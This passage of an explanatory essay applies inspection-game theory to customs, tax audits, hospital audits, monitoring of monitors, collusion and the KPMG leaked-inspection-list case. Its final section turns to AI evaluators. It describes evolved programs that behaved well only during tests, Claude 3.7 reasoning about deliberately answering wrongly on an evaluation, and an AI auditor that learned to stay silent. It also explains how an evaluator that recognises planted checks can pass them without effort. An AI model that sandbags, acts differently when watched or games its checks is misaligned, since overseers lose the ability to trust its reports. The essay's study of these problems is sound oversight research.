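In the smuggler games described earlier, customs chooses which nights to patrol rather than which routes. *An Inspection Game with Smuggler's Decision on the Amount of Contraband* (Hohzaki, 2011) notes that Thomas and Nisgav solved their game numerically, one night at a time, before *A generalized inspection game* (Baston and Bostock, 1991) gave an explicit formula. *A remark on the customs and smuggler game* (Garnaev, 1994) added a third patrol boat. These games assume that the cargo is worth the same every night.

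In Sakaguchi's *Customs vs. Smuggler Game with a Random Amount of Cargo* (2003), the size of the cargo varies at random between 0 and 1, and customs has a risk signal because an informant reports the size each night. Suppose there are two nights and customs can patrol on only one of them. The smuggler crosses at most once and loses the value of the cargo if caught. If the first night's cargo is x, customs should patrol that night with probability 2x/(4x + 1), which is 40 per cent for the largest possible cargo and 14 per cent for one a tenth of that size.

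Customs should not always patrol after a tip about a full cargo, even if the tip is perfectly reliable. If it did, the smuggler would stay at home and cross safely on the second night. In equilibrium the smuggler sails only 20 per cent of the time with the largest cargo, compared with 71 per cent with the small one.

In Hohzaki's model, a smuggler chooses how much to send and pays a fixed penalty if caught. Suppose it is the last day, the penalty is 10, and a patrol catches the smuggler 50 per cent of the time, misses the cargo 30 per cent of the time, and otherwise seizes the cargo but lets the smuggler escape. A 59 per cent chance of a patrol is then enough to deter a shipment worth 5, but a shipment worth 10 requires 83 per cent. If the cargo is worth more than about 16.7, the smuggler will sail even when a patrol is certain. A fixed penalty therefore makes the largest shipments, which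 customs most wants to stop, the hardest to deter.

Patrols also take time to travel between locations. *A stochastic game framework for patrolling a border* (Darlington, Glazebrook and colleagues, 2022) models cooperating smugglers who choose how much to send across a border, and a single patroller who incurs a penalty for moving between locations. The simple rule for dividing inspections ignores travel, so it suits a port where staff can open any container more than it suits a long coastline.

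### How many containers must customs open to stop a bomb?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the main fear shifted from untaxed goods to a nuclear weapon in a container, and American officials considered scanning every container. *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight* (2011) uses public data in a model of terrorists' decisions and concludes that partial inspection may deter them under some circumstances. But Deutsch and colleagues, summarising the same work, write that customs will probably have to inspect everything unless the defender can threaten severe retaliation.

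The deterrence threshold g/(g + f) shows why. If a successful attack is worth ten times as much to a terrorist group as it loses by failing, the threshold is 10/11, or 91 per cent. If inspections find only 80 per cent of bombs, even opening every container will not deter the attack. The threat of retaliation increases f, but only if the terrorists believe it. In *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons*, Shan and Zhuang (2014) warn that they may not, and extend the earlier model to include the threat's credibility.

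Inspectors also have to prepare for several kinds of weapon. *Analytical method to identify the number of containers to inspect* looks for the best proportion of containers to screen when attackers might send nuclear bombs, dirty bombs or assault rifles. An inspection rate that deters rifle smugglers may be far too low for a nuclear bomb. According to a review of the paper, the defender announces in advance how many containers it will inspect, so this is another commitment model.

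More inspection also means more congestion. Wein, Wilkins and colleagues (2006), in *Preventing the Importation of Illicit Nuclear Materials in Shipping Containers*, look for the best inspection strategy within limits on budget and congestion. Their system has 11 layers, starting with shipper certification, container seals and targeting software, followed by radiation detectors, gamma-ray images and manual searches. Inspectors using such a system have to decide how often to use each test, since a quick radiation check can cover far more containers than a manual search.

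### Auditing what people report

Tax offices and lenders use a different kind of signal, which comes from the inspectee. Robert Townsend introduced the standard model, called costly state verification, in 1979. In this model, a borrower knows how well a project has done, but the lender can find out only by paying for an audit.

Suppose the project returns either 100 or 20 with equal probability. The borrower should repay 60 after a good result and 20 after a bad one, and an audit costs 10. A borrower gains nothing by overstating success, so the lender needs to audit only reports of failure. Auditing all of them costs an average of 5 per loan. This resembles an ordinary debt contract, in which the lender investigates only when the borrower fails to pay.

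Random audits are cheaper than auditing every reported failure. A successful borrower who reports honestly keeps 40. One who falsely reports failure keeps 80 if the lender doesn't audit and nothing if it does, assuming the contract lets the lender seize everything from a liar. Auditing half of the reported failures is enough to make honesty as profitable as lying on average, and it halves the expected cost to 2.5.

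With more than two possible reports, the audit probability should depend on what the person reports. Suppose that equal numbers of taxpayers have incomes of 20, 60 and 100 and owe 6, 18 and 30 in tax. A person caught cheating pays the missing tax and a fine of 36. Taxpayers who earn 100 are the most tempted to cheat. Reporting 20 saves them 24 in tax, so to deter this the tax office must audit reports of 20 with probability 24/60, or 0.4. Reporting 60 saves them 12, which requires a probability of 12/48, or 0.25. Reports of 100 need no audits. For every 300 honest taxpayers, this policy takes 65 audits, whereas auditing every report with probability 0.4 would take 120.

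Border and Sobel (1987) and Mookherjee and Png (1989) analysed such policies in general and found that the inspector should also reward honest people whom it audits. In the example, the tax office could charge everyone who reports 20 an extra 2 and refund about 5.3 to those who pass an audit. Honest low earners would pay the same on average, but a liar would never get the refund, so the audit probability for these reports could fall from 0.40 to 0.38. The drawback is that the amount an honest low earner pays would now vary slightly depending on whether they are audited.

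### When the tax office cannot commit

These audit policies make everyone honest, so a tax office that has not committed to them would have no reason to carry them out. Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986) studied a tax compliance game without commitment, in which some taxpayers always report honestly.

Suppose that 500 taxpayers have low incomes and 500 have high incomes. An audit costs the tax office 2 and brings in 20 if it exposes a cheat, so auditing reports of low income is worthwhile only if at least one in ten is false. Since the 500 low earners report truthfully, about 56 high earners must cheat to reach that share. In equilibrium, 28 per cent of the high earners who are willing to cheat will do so if there are 200 of them, and 14 per cent if there are 400. The number of cheats is the same in both cases because, if there were any more, the tax office would audit everyone who reported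 a low income.

If only 50 high earners are willing to cheat, all 50 cheat and the office audits no one, because fewer than one low report in ten is false. A campaign that makes taxpayers more honest therefore doesn't change the number of cheats until it has persuaded nearly all of those willing to cheat.

Cheats are also harder to find when many people truthfully report low incomes. If 800 of the 1,000 taxpayers had low incomes, audits would be worthwhile only if at least 89 people cheated. A tax office that can divide low reports into more informative groups, for example by occupation, can concentrate its audits on the groups with fewer honest people.

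### What if everyone lies at once?

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies a large number of people who claim benefits or credit. Its example is an American benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency commits to an audit probability for each kind of claim. The paper assumes that applicants who are indifferent between options choose the one that is worst for the agency, whereas Maschler assumed that an indifferent inspectee chooses the one that is best for the inspector.

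In one of their cases, half of the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2, and an audited applicant who has falsely claimed 2 pays a penalty of 4. People entitled to 1 are indifferent between honesty and lying when the audit probability is 1/4. At exactly that probability they all lie and the agency's payoff is 0.25, but just above it they are all honest and the payoff is nearly 1.875. As in Maschler's game, a small safety margin costs the agency almost nothing.

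A fixed number of audits is more dangerous. Suppose there are 100 applicants and the agency can audit 20 of the people who claim the higher payment. If everyone is honest, 50 people claim it and each faces an audit with probability 0.4, which is enough to deter lying. If everyone claims it, the probability drops to 0.2 and lying is profitable. Both situations are equilibria, so the agency may face either no fraud or the maximum amount with the same budget. Das and colleagues show that the agency can use its audits to rule out the equilibrium with fraud if it has more than 25, but not otherwise.

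When the agency pays for each audit instead of having a fixed budget, it may prefer to tolerate some lying. Das and colleagues find a nearly optimal policy under which applicants entitled to less than a cut-off all make the same false claim and everyone else is honest. The agency never audits claims below the cut-off and makes false claims above it almost equally attractive, much as customs did with routes A and B. In their simulations, higher penalties reduce the number of audits needed. An agency that maximises the welfare of everyone involved tolerates more lying than one that considers only its own finances, because a wrongly paid benefit still has value to the recipient.

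### Choosing the punishment as well

An organisation that audits its own staff can usually decide how severely to punish them. In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) consider a hospital whose employees might look at patients' records without permission. The hospital commits to a probability of auditing each record and a level of punishment. Severe punishment has a drawback whether or not anyone breaks the rules, because heavy fines create a climate of fear that may make staff less productive.

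Suppose an employee could look at a celebrity's record, worth 10 to the employee, or a neighbour's, worth 5. The hospital can audit one of the two. If the audit uncovers a violation, the employee gains nothing from it and pays a fine. When the fine is zero, the hospital does best to audit the celebrity's record two-thirds of the time, and the employee still looks at it. If an undetected violation costs the hospital 10 and a detected one costs 4, its average loss is 6.

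With a fine of about 7.1, the hospital can deter both violations by auditing the celebrity's record 59 per cent of the time and the neighbour's 41 per cent. If the hospital loses 0.5 in goodwill for each unit of the fine, it loses 3.5 in total, which is still better than having no fine. A smaller fine would be worse than either, because the hospital would lose goodwill without preventing the violation. The hospital should do without a fine only if it would lose more than about 0.85 in goodwill per unit.

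Blocki and colleagues prove that when the best audit plan includes a fine and does not put every audit on one target, each target the employee does not attack is either unaudited or exactly as attractive as the one they do attack. This allows them to compute a nearly optimal plan efficiently, even though setting the fine along with the audit probabilities makes the problem much harder than one with a fixed penalty. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors who can each check only certain targets, for example because they lack the expertise or authority for others.

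Blocki and colleagues describe a hospital practice called "break the glass", in which staff may override access restrictions in an emergency but know that the hospital will audit the override. This lets a doctor see an unconscious patient's records without waiting for approval, and it directs auditors to a small set of unusual cases. The hospital still has to audit some routine accesses, because an employee with ordinary access to a record can misuse it without an override.

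### What auditors can find out

To use these models, an inspector has to know what a violation is worth to the inspectee at each target. In the port example, suppose a load on route B is really worth 8 instead of 6, with the fine still four times its value. At the inspection rates customs has chosen, route B brings the smuggler 5 and route A only 3.75, so all the smuggling moves to B. Customs would notice this only if it kept inspecting B and compared the results.

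Inspectors' own records can help them decide where to check. In the equilibrium that Deutsch and colleagues describe, an extra inspection saves the same amount at every inspected target. In the port example, the smuggler uses route A twice as often as route B, but customs saves 20 from a catch on A and 40 from one on B, so the average saving per inspection is 13.3 on both. If an auditor's records show that checks on one group save more than checks on another, the auditor should move some checks to the first group. This comparison doesn't work for an inspector whose commitment deters everyone, because none of its checks find anything.

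Das and colleagues offer a method for an agency that does not know how many applicants are entitled to each payment. The agency tries different audit policies, observes its own payoff and gradually favours the policies that do well. Over many rounds, its average payoff approaches that of the best fixed policy. But the agency must know the payments, the penalties and the value of serving each applicant, and its audits must always detect lies. Das and colleagues leave unreliable audits to future work. Blocki and colleagues assume that someone outside the hospital, such as a journalist or a government agency, discovers the violations that its auditors miss. Many violations never come to light, so a hospital that relied on outside discoveries would underestimate its losses.

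*A risk based game model for rational inspections in port state control* relies more on data. It studies how countries inspect foreign ships in their ports, drawing on 49,328 inspection reports from 2015 to 2017. It uses about 10,000 of these, all on bulk carriers, to estimate how often inspectors detain ships of different quality from better and worse companies. These estimates determine payoffs in an inspection game between the port authority and the shipowner.

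These records cover only ships that inspectors chose to board. If inspectors used signs of trouble that the records leave out, the detention rate among boarded ships would overstate the share of other ships that would have been detained if boarded. An authority can measure the difference by also boarding a small random sample, and it will find out whether owners have started to avoid the traits that raise a ship's risk score.

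## Who checks the checkers, and how?

The models so far mostly assume that inspectors are honest and careful. But an auditor can sign accounts without reading them, and a customs officer can wave a container through after a glance. Inspectors are therefore also inspectees, whose violation is a careless or false verdict that saves effort or earns a bribe if nobody notices.

Someone else then has to check the evaluator. The simplest tool is a spot check, which compares the evaluator's verdict on a randomly chosen item with a trusted answer. For example, in a large class where students grade each other's essays, a teaching assistant can regrade a few.

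### How many verdicts to check

Suppose care takes the evaluator 1 unit of time and effort per item. A careful evaluator is wrong on 5 per cent of items, and one who guesses is wrong on 40 per cent. The evaluator loses 20 units whenever a spot check reveals a wrong verdict. If the inspector checks each item with probability p, the evaluator's average loss per item is 1 + p × 0.05 × 20 = 1 + p with care and p × 0.40 × 20 = 8p with guessing. Care is at least as good as guessing if 1 + p ≤ 8p, so the spot-check rate must be at least 1/7, or about 14 per cent.

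In general, the required rate is

p = c/(F(e₀ − e₁)),

where c is the cost of care, F the penalty, and e₀ and e₁ the error rates without and with care. This differs from the earlier threshold g/(g + f) because a careless evaluator keeps the effort it has saved even when a check exposes it, and because a careful one sometimes pays the penalty too. At a rate of 1/7, honest mistakes cost a careful evaluator 1/7 per item. Doubling the penalty halves the number of checks but leaves this average loss unchanged, since the fines become rarer and larger.

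The trusted answers also need to be reliable. If verdicts are either pass or fail and the trusted answers are wrong one time in ten, the required rate rises to about 18 per cent.

Not everyone makes this calculation. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) varied the rate of monitoring in a field experiment with employees. A significant fraction behaved like the theory's rational cheaters, but a substantial proportion didn't respond to the monitoring rate at all. The difference was related to how employees felt the employer treated them generally. If an inspector falls short of the threshold, then, some evaluators will probably stop being careful, but not all of them.

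### When almost nothing is wrong

In many checking jobs, faults are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of items are faulty, and that care finds every fault and raises no false alarms. An evaluator that passes everything is right 99 per cent of the time. With a penalty of 20, it loses an average of 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 per item even if the inspector rechecks every item. That is less than the 1 it would lose by taking care, so no spot-check rate is high enough to make care worthwhile. The penalty would have to be at least 100 if the inspector rechecked everything, and at least 700 if it rechecked one item in seven.

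Accuracy is also a misleading measure of such an evaluator. A careful evaluator that still misjudged 5 per cent of items would make five times as many mistakes as one that never looked. And the better the people under inspection behave, the less reason their checkers have to look. The same problem affects AI auditors trained by reward, such as the one Agarwal and colleagues study.

The inspector can get round this by making faults more common. It plants known errors to see whether the evaluator reports them, and because it already knows the answers, it doesn't need an expert to recheck those items. With planted errors in 5 per cent of items, an evaluator that passes everything loses 0.05 × 20 = 1 per item, the same as it would lose by checking carefully. A few more planted errors, or some spot checks on the other items, make careful checking the better choice. If careful checking finds only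 80 per cent of the planted errors, the inspector has to plant them in at least 6.25 per cent of items.

An evaluator in this example sees about five planted errors for every real one. The inspector has to track the planted errors, remove them all before anyone uses the work, and make them hard to recognise. If the evaluator can spot half of them at a glance, it will report those and pass everything else, losing only 0.5 per item. The inspector would then have to plant errors in 10 per cent of items. If the evaluator can recognise all of them, it will not examine the rest, however many errors the inspector plants.

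A lazy evaluator could also report a fault in every item. It would then flag all the planted errors without looking, so the inspector needs a way to detect false reports. In the example, rechecking slightly more than 5 per cent of the reported faults is enough, because nearly all of those items are sound. Where someone has to repair every reported fault, they will discover the false reports anyway.

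### Paying a monitor for accuracy

Rahman's *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010 working paper; article published in 2012) starts from the same difficulty. Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to compare the cash in the till with the night's bills. If she offers a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob will report one without counting. If she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to lie, but also no reason to count.

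In Rahman's solution, Ann occasionally takes money from the till in secret. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn him his wage.

Rahman then considers an owner with a worker and a monitor. The owner usually asks the worker to work but occasionally, in secret, asks him to shirk. Suppose the owner does this 5 per cent of the time, and watching the worker costs the monitor 1. The owner pays the monitor 1/0.95, or about 1.05, for correctly reporting work and 1/0.05, or 20, for correctly reporting shirking. A monitor who watches collects 2 on average, which leaves 1 after the cost of watching. A monitor who always gives the same report without watching collects 1 on average, whichever report he gives. Watching is just worthwhile, as it was for the evaluator when the penalty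 was 20 and 5 per cent of items contained planted errors.

The owner needs the arranged shirking because if the worker always worked, the monitor would stop watching, and the worker would then stop working. But the owner can make the shirking as rare as it likes by raising the reward for reporting it. Rahman calls this virtual enforcement, meaning that the owner can get as close as it wants to an outcome it can't achieve exactly. If the worker shirks on request one time in a thousand, the monitor must receive 1,000 for reporting it, which few employers could promise.

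The general theorem gives the condition for such an arrangement to be possible whatever the parties' preferences: every way of disobeying the desired plan must change the probabilities of the reports the owner receives, at least under some behaviour that the owner could occasionally request from the others. Rahman avoids an endless chain of monitors because this condition applies to the workers' disobedience but not to every departure by the monitor.

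If a monitor departs from instructions in a way that changes the reports, the owner can use payments to discourage it. If the departure never changes the reports, whatever anyone else does, it must reveal the workers' violations as well as proper monitoring would, so the owner can tolerate it. The monitor might then prefer a further departure, but the same argument applies to that one, and the chain of departures must end if the number of possible actions is finite.

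The theorem assumes that payments can be as large as necessary and that the owner keeps its promises. An owner who could deny having arranged a violation could avoid paying the largest reward, much as an inspector saves money by skipping a promised visit. Arranged shirking also reduces output. Rahman suggests avoiding this by asking the worker to do something harmless instead, such as changing the colour of his socks. This would work only if the monitor had to watch the work to notice the change, since otherwise he would check the socks and not the work.

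Many organisations already use such tests. Rahman mentions American airport security, which superimposes images of bombs on baggage inspectors' screens. He also mentions police departments that dropped wallets of marked money near randomly selected officers to see whether they would hand them in. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, mixes images of known quality with the others that workers judge. These examples show that the method is practical, but not how much more carefully people work because of it.

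The same problem arises when people outsource long calculations to computers they don't control. One party performs the calculation, and others earn a reward for reporting a wrong result. If the results are nearly always right, repeating the calculation takes computing time and usually earns nothing, so the checkers stop checking. A wrong result can then go unnoticed. Programmers call this the verifier's dilemma.

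One remedy is the forced error. The rules occasionally require the calculating party to submit a wrong result. They exempt that party from the usual penalty and offer a large reward to whoever reports the mistake. If a check costs 1 and one result in 100 is a forced error, each checker must expect at least 100 for reporting one to make checking worthwhile. If ten checkers share the reward, it must total at least 1,000.

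### Can evaluators check each other?

Trusted answers are hard to obtain, so one alternative is to compare evaluators with each other. This method, called peer prediction, rewards an evaluator according to how its reports relate to those of its peers. In the simplest version, two evaluators judge the same item and both earn a reward if they agree.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that evaluators can agree without doing the work. Students who grade essays can see at a glance how long each one is. If they all pass the long essays and fail the short ones, they will agree every time.

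Suppose the evaluators in the earlier example lose 20 whenever they disagree with a randomly chosen peer, and nobody checks them against a trusted answer. Judging by length gives the wrong verdict on 40 per cent of essays. The table shows an evaluator's average loss per essay, including the cost of care, if careful evaluators make mistakes independently.

| | The others are careful | The others judge by length |
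|---|---|---|
| Evaluator is careful | 2.9 | 9.2 |
| Evaluator judges by length | 8.2 | 0 |

Both situations are equilibria, because an evaluator does best by doing what the others do, whether they evaluate carefully or judge by length. But the evaluators are all better off if none of them reads the essays.

Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme can avoid this problem if it uses only the evaluators' reports and works without prior knowledge of the statistics of their information. For every such scheme, there are circumstances in which careful evaluators would all be better off using an effortless signal, because the scheme has no way to distinguish the two kinds of information.

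They then allow some spot checks and compare two ways of paying for the unchecked items, a fixed amount and a reward for agreement with peers. Rewarding agreement requires more spot checks than paying the fixed amount.

In the example, with a fixed payment, the spot-check rate has to reach 14 per cent to make care an evaluator's best choice whatever the others do. With a penalty for disagreement on the unchecked essays, the rate has to reach 33 per cent before evaluators are better off all being careful than all judging by length. It has to reach 61 per cent before an evaluator would read the essays while everyone else judged by length, because below that rate the penalty for disagreeing with the others is too high.

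Gao and colleagues prove that the fixed payment never needs more spot checks than another scheme if that scheme meets one condition. Even if judging carefully took no effort and nobody made spot checks, judging by the effortless signal must still be an equilibrium under that scheme, and a better one for the evaluators than reporting honestly. They show that all the schemes they know of that need no advance statistics meet this condition under a particular way of rewarding agreement with trusted answers, though some also need a suitable scoring rule.

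The result is about what an inspector can guarantee. Evaluators who start out careful may stay careful, as the first column of the table shows, and then the agreement scheme needs no trusted answers. Such schemes are most promising when evaluators can't communicate and share no obvious shortcut. Laboratory evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which people reported truthfully under peer prediction and one in which they settled on uninformative answers.

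They also count only the spot checks, not the payments, which suits a teacher who rewards students with marks better than a company that pays workers. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) proposes a way to compare schemes when trusted answers are costly. An agreement scheme scores 1 if it does as well as spot-checking every task, and 0 if it does no better than paying at random.

A system can also arrange its evaluators in layers. In one that de Alfaro and colleagues proposed in 2015, teachers check the students in the top layer, and rewards for agreement motivate the layers below. Honest grading is the only equilibrium if the top layer has strong enough incentives, but every student has to know which layer they are in.

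No spot-checking scheme can make evaluators work if a signal they get without effort predicts the trusted answer. Gao and colleagues note that the inspector would not want them to work in that case, but this assumes that the signal is as good on unchecked items as on checked ones. An evaluator who can recognise planted errors, for example, can pass every check without effort, but that ability doesn't help them judge the other items.

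### When the checker and the checked make a deal

An evaluator may also report what the inspectee wants in exchange for payment. In the running example, an inspectee gains 10 from an undetected violation and loses 40 from a detected one, so once an auditor has found the violation, the inspectee would pay up to 50 for a clean report. If the fine doubles to 80, it would pay up to 90.

Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, study this effect in a model of shareholders, a manager and an auditor. Raising the manager's punishment raises the bribe the manager may offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. The shareholders therefore shouldn't aim for maximum deterrence, even if there is no limit on punishments. In the model, internal auditors cost nothing but may collude, while external auditors are expensive but honest. The best contract may use both, sending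 an external auditor at random.

Suppose an external auditor re-examines one clean report in ten and always detects whether it is false. A bribe then protects the inspectee only nine times in ten, so the inspectee will pay at most 45 for it. The internal auditor will refuse the bribe if the punishment for a false report is more than 450. If the inspectee's fine doubles, the punishment must exceed 810.

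An organisation may be unable to find a supervisor it knows is honest. In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996), it sends two corruptible supervisors who report separately. If their reports differ, the organisation rewards the truthful supervisor, who has evidence, and punishes the other. An inspectee willing to spend 50 on bribes can offer each supervisor at most 25. If the reward and the punishment are both slightly higher than 25, each supervisor reports truthfully whatever the other does, so their reports match and the organisation never pays the reward.

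Two supervisors cost twice as much as one, so the principal would prefer to send the second only occasionally. Kofman and Lawarrée find that, with rewards and punishments of reasonable size, occasional checks fail to prevent bribery if the supervisors always know whether they are first or second, and also if they never know. The checks work if the principal sometimes tells the second supervisor that he is second, and the inspectee doesn't know when this has happened. A supervisor who knows that a colleague has already taken a bribe can earn the reward by exposing it, so he will demand more than the inspectee can profitably pay. The two supervisors must not be able to talk to each other, and repeated dealings make collusion more likely.

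*Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) shows that uncertainty about the monitor's own incentives can help too. Suppose the inspectee in the running example knows that its monitor stands to lose 25 by taking a bribe. It offers 25, which effectively cuts the penalty for a detected violation from 40 to 15. Now suppose the monitor's potential loss is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 50, and only the monitor knows it. The average loss is the same and the inspectee's best offer is still 25, but the offer succeeds only half the time. Detection now costs the inspectee 27.5 on average, and the inspection rate needed for deterrence falls from 40 to 27 per cent. Ortner and Chassang caution that whether random incentives are best depends on what private information the parties already have.

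Preventing every bribe may cost more than it is worth. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996), the principal can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones, so it has to reward both for refusing bribes. If few auditors are dishonest, most of that money goes to people who would have refused anyway.

Planted errors can expose only one of the two kinds of collusion that Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) distinguish in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*. In one, the supervisor agrees beforehand not to look, and so will miss the planted errors. In the other, the supervisor looks but agrees to misreport the findings. A supervisor who looks carefully can report every planted error and still hide a real violation, because the inspectee can point out which fault is its own.

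A monitor can collude without being bribed. In Acemoglu's *A Dynamic Model of Collusion*, a monitor goes easy on the agent because it expects to benefit from a continuing relationship and the agent can influence those benefits. An auditor who wants to keep a client has much the same incentive.

### KPMG and the leaked inspection list

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the work of company auditors. It selects some of their audits and keeps its choices secret until it notifies the firm concerned. KPMG obtained the list of its audits to be inspected in advance, according to *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The firm admitted the facts in the order.

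The regulator had found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected in 2013. KPMG made better inspection results a priority and in 2015 hired one of the regulator's associate directors, who brought that year's list of audits to be inspected and the criteria for choosing them. His superiors at KPMG had him share what he knew with a consultant who was trying to predict the next year's selection. In March 2016, an inspector still working for the regulator phoned a former colleague at KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients whose audits had been selected for inspection.

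KPMG had already issued its audit reports on these clients, but its rules allowed staff 45 days to assemble the final files. Senior staff used this time to review the papers for seven banks on the list and suggest changes. To hide the purpose, one of them told colleagues that the review was routine and covered all 35 banks in an internal monitoring programme.

In the inspections that followed, the regulator did not criticize how KPMG had audited the banks' general allowances for loan losses, which had been a persistent weakness. It even singled out two of the audits as unusually good and wanted to learn why. After the leak came to light, it inspected the audits of ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in the auditing of loan-loss allowances at six of them.

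With the same six-in-ten chance of a deficiency at each of the seven banks, all seven would have passed less than 0.2 per cent of the time. The difference is large, and it is what one would expect when inspectees know where the inspector will look. But the comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the regulator doesn't select banks at random and its inspectors may have looked harder after the scandal.

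The earlier spot-check example shows how misleading such inspections can be. An evaluator who knows in advance which seventh of the items the inspector will check can be careful with those and guess the rest. The checks will then show an error rate of 5 per cent, while the true rate is 35 per cent.

In February 2017, KPMG staff received a leaked list of 47 planned inspections and began warning the partners in charge of some of the audits. One of these partners became suspicious, and her concerns reached the firm's management. KPMG then reported the leak to the regulator, whose own checks hadn't uncovered it.

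The SEC's settlement with KPMG also covered cheating on the firm's internal training exams (*KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). Auditors had shared answers, and some had lowered the pass mark by changing a number in a web link, which let them pass with fewer than a quarter of their answers correct. The inspections and the exams could show how well auditors worked only if the auditors didn't know the questions in advance or control the marking.

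The leak also resembles collusion without bribes. The SEC's original charges, *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018), alleged that the inspector who passed on the 2016 and 2017 lists was seeking a job at KPMG at the time. So a regulator can't rely on secrecy alone if its staff hope to work for the firms they inspect.

It also cannot count on the criminal law. After an appeals court ruled in another case that confidential regulatory information is not "property" under the federal wire fraud law, the courts threw out the convictions of four of the six people charged and approved the dismissal of the indictments against the other two, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024).

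A leaked inspection list is much more useful to a firm that gets it early. When KPMG obtained the 2015 list, it had already locked the files for all but two of the audits, and it apparently changed no papers. The 2016 list arrived while staff could still edit the files, and the 2017 list while the audits were still under way. KPMG has since required staff to lock electronic papers within two business days of issuing a report. This leaves less time to alter the record of a finished audit, but a firm that learns the list earlier can still put its best people on the selected audits. The regulator could prevent that by choosing which audits to inspect only after firms have locked their files.

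## Which of these results hold for AI evaluators that may respond strategically?

Developers use AI models to grade answers, review code and monitor other AI systems, and someone has to check this work too. A model earns no wage and pays no fine, so an inspector who wants to use the earlier formulas must first decide what to count as its gain g and penalty f.

### What an AI evaluator can gain or lose

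The closest equivalent is the training signal. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a guess scores as well as a careful verdict whenever nobody checks it, training makes guesses more common, while low scores after checks make them rarer. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentivized" only in this sense and don't assume that the model thinks about rewards. A developer can also retrain a model that does badly, or withdraw it from use.

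Behaviour can look strategic without any reasoning behind it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves and evolve. The experimenters wanted to prevent fast replication but measured it only during certain test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast at all other times.

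Some models reason about being checked. In another of their examples, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 had read that a high biology score would prevent its deployment. In its written reasoning, it first planned to give some wrong answers, then concluded that it was probably being tested on ethical behaviour. It submitted correct answers.

A model that has only been shaped by rewards responds to the checks it met in training, so announcing a check rate to it has no effect. Once training ends, a check can still catch a bad verdict, but it deters later ones only if the developer uses the result for more training. But careful habits should outlast the checks that produced them, as long as the model cannot tell that the checks have stopped. A model that reasons about checks responds to what it believes about current checking, so it may be influenced by an announced rate or by news that the inspector has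 run out of money.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

In the game that Agarwal and colleagues study, a solver answers questions and an auditor decides whether to challenge each answer. Let G be the advantage that a persuasive wrong answer has in training, and D the difference between the solver's reward for an answer that passes and for one that fails an audit. The auditor earns R for catching a wrong answer, loses W for challenging a sound one, and pays A for every audit. In the mixed equilibrium,

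audit rate = G/D

share of wrong answers = (W + A)/(R + W).

Suppose G is 1, D is 5, R is 10, W is 1 and A is 0.1. The auditor then challenges 20 per cent of answers, and 10 per cent of answers are wrong. Doubling D to 10 halves the audit rate and leaves the share of wrong answers unchanged. This is the penalty paradox again, but here training makes the auditor challenge fewer answers when there are fewer errors to catch.

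Unlike a tax office, the developer sets nearly all of these payoffs. Raising R from 10 to 100, for example, cuts the share of wrong answers to about 1 per cent. In principle the developer can put the equilibrium anywhere, but the models may cycle around it instead of settling, and there may be no setting of their weights that produces the required rates. The developer's preferred outcome, correct answers without audits, is not an equilibrium while G is above zero.

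Agarwal and colleagues therefore keep changing the rewards. After each round of training, a program chooses one of eight reward tables, favouring tables that recently gave good results on separate problems.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small open model for programming, as both solver and auditor. The solver writes a Python program or declines to answer. The auditor reads the program and either writes one test meant to expose a bug or stays silent. The benchmark's own tests determine who was right. Training lasted 80 rounds. The table shows how often the solver submitted a wrong program on 200 problems not used in training, with eight attempts at each.

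| Training method | Wrong programs as a share of all attempts |
|---|---|
| None (start of training) | 0.619 |
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 0.286 |
| Solver and auditor, fixed default rewards | 0.598 |
| Solver and auditor, fixed right-or-wrong rewards | 0.608 |
| Solver alone | 0.622 |

The improvement is large, but most of it seems to come from the solver learning when to decline. When the experimenters forced the trained solver to answer everything, 58 per cent of its programs failed, which was not much better than the untrained model. On the problems it would have declined, 86 per cent failed. Knowing when to decline is useful for any evaluator, but a low error rate by itself proves little, since a solver trained alone with a small reward for declining declined 97.5 per cent of the problems and was wrong on only 1 per cent.

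In the run with fixed default rewards, the auditor was silent 99.7 per cent of the time partway through training. The solver earned 1 for a correct program, 0.1 for a wrong one that the auditor missed and 0.1 for declining, and it lost 1 when the auditor caught a mistake. With a silent auditor, a wrong program earned as much as declining and a correct one earned more, so the solver had no reason to decline. To make declining the better choice, the auditor would have had to catch 9 per cent of wrong programs if the solver had one chance in ten of being right, and 35 per cent if it had three chances in ten.

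Agarwal and colleagues attribute the auditor's silence to the penalty paradox, arguing that it had less to gain as correct programs became common. This can't be the whole explanation, because about 60 per cent of the solver's attempts on the held-out problems were still wrong at the end. A simpler explanation may be the auditor's rewards, which were −2 for a malformed test, 1 for a successful catch and 0 for silence. An auditor that is bad at writing tests would therefore learn to stay silent, even when errors are common.

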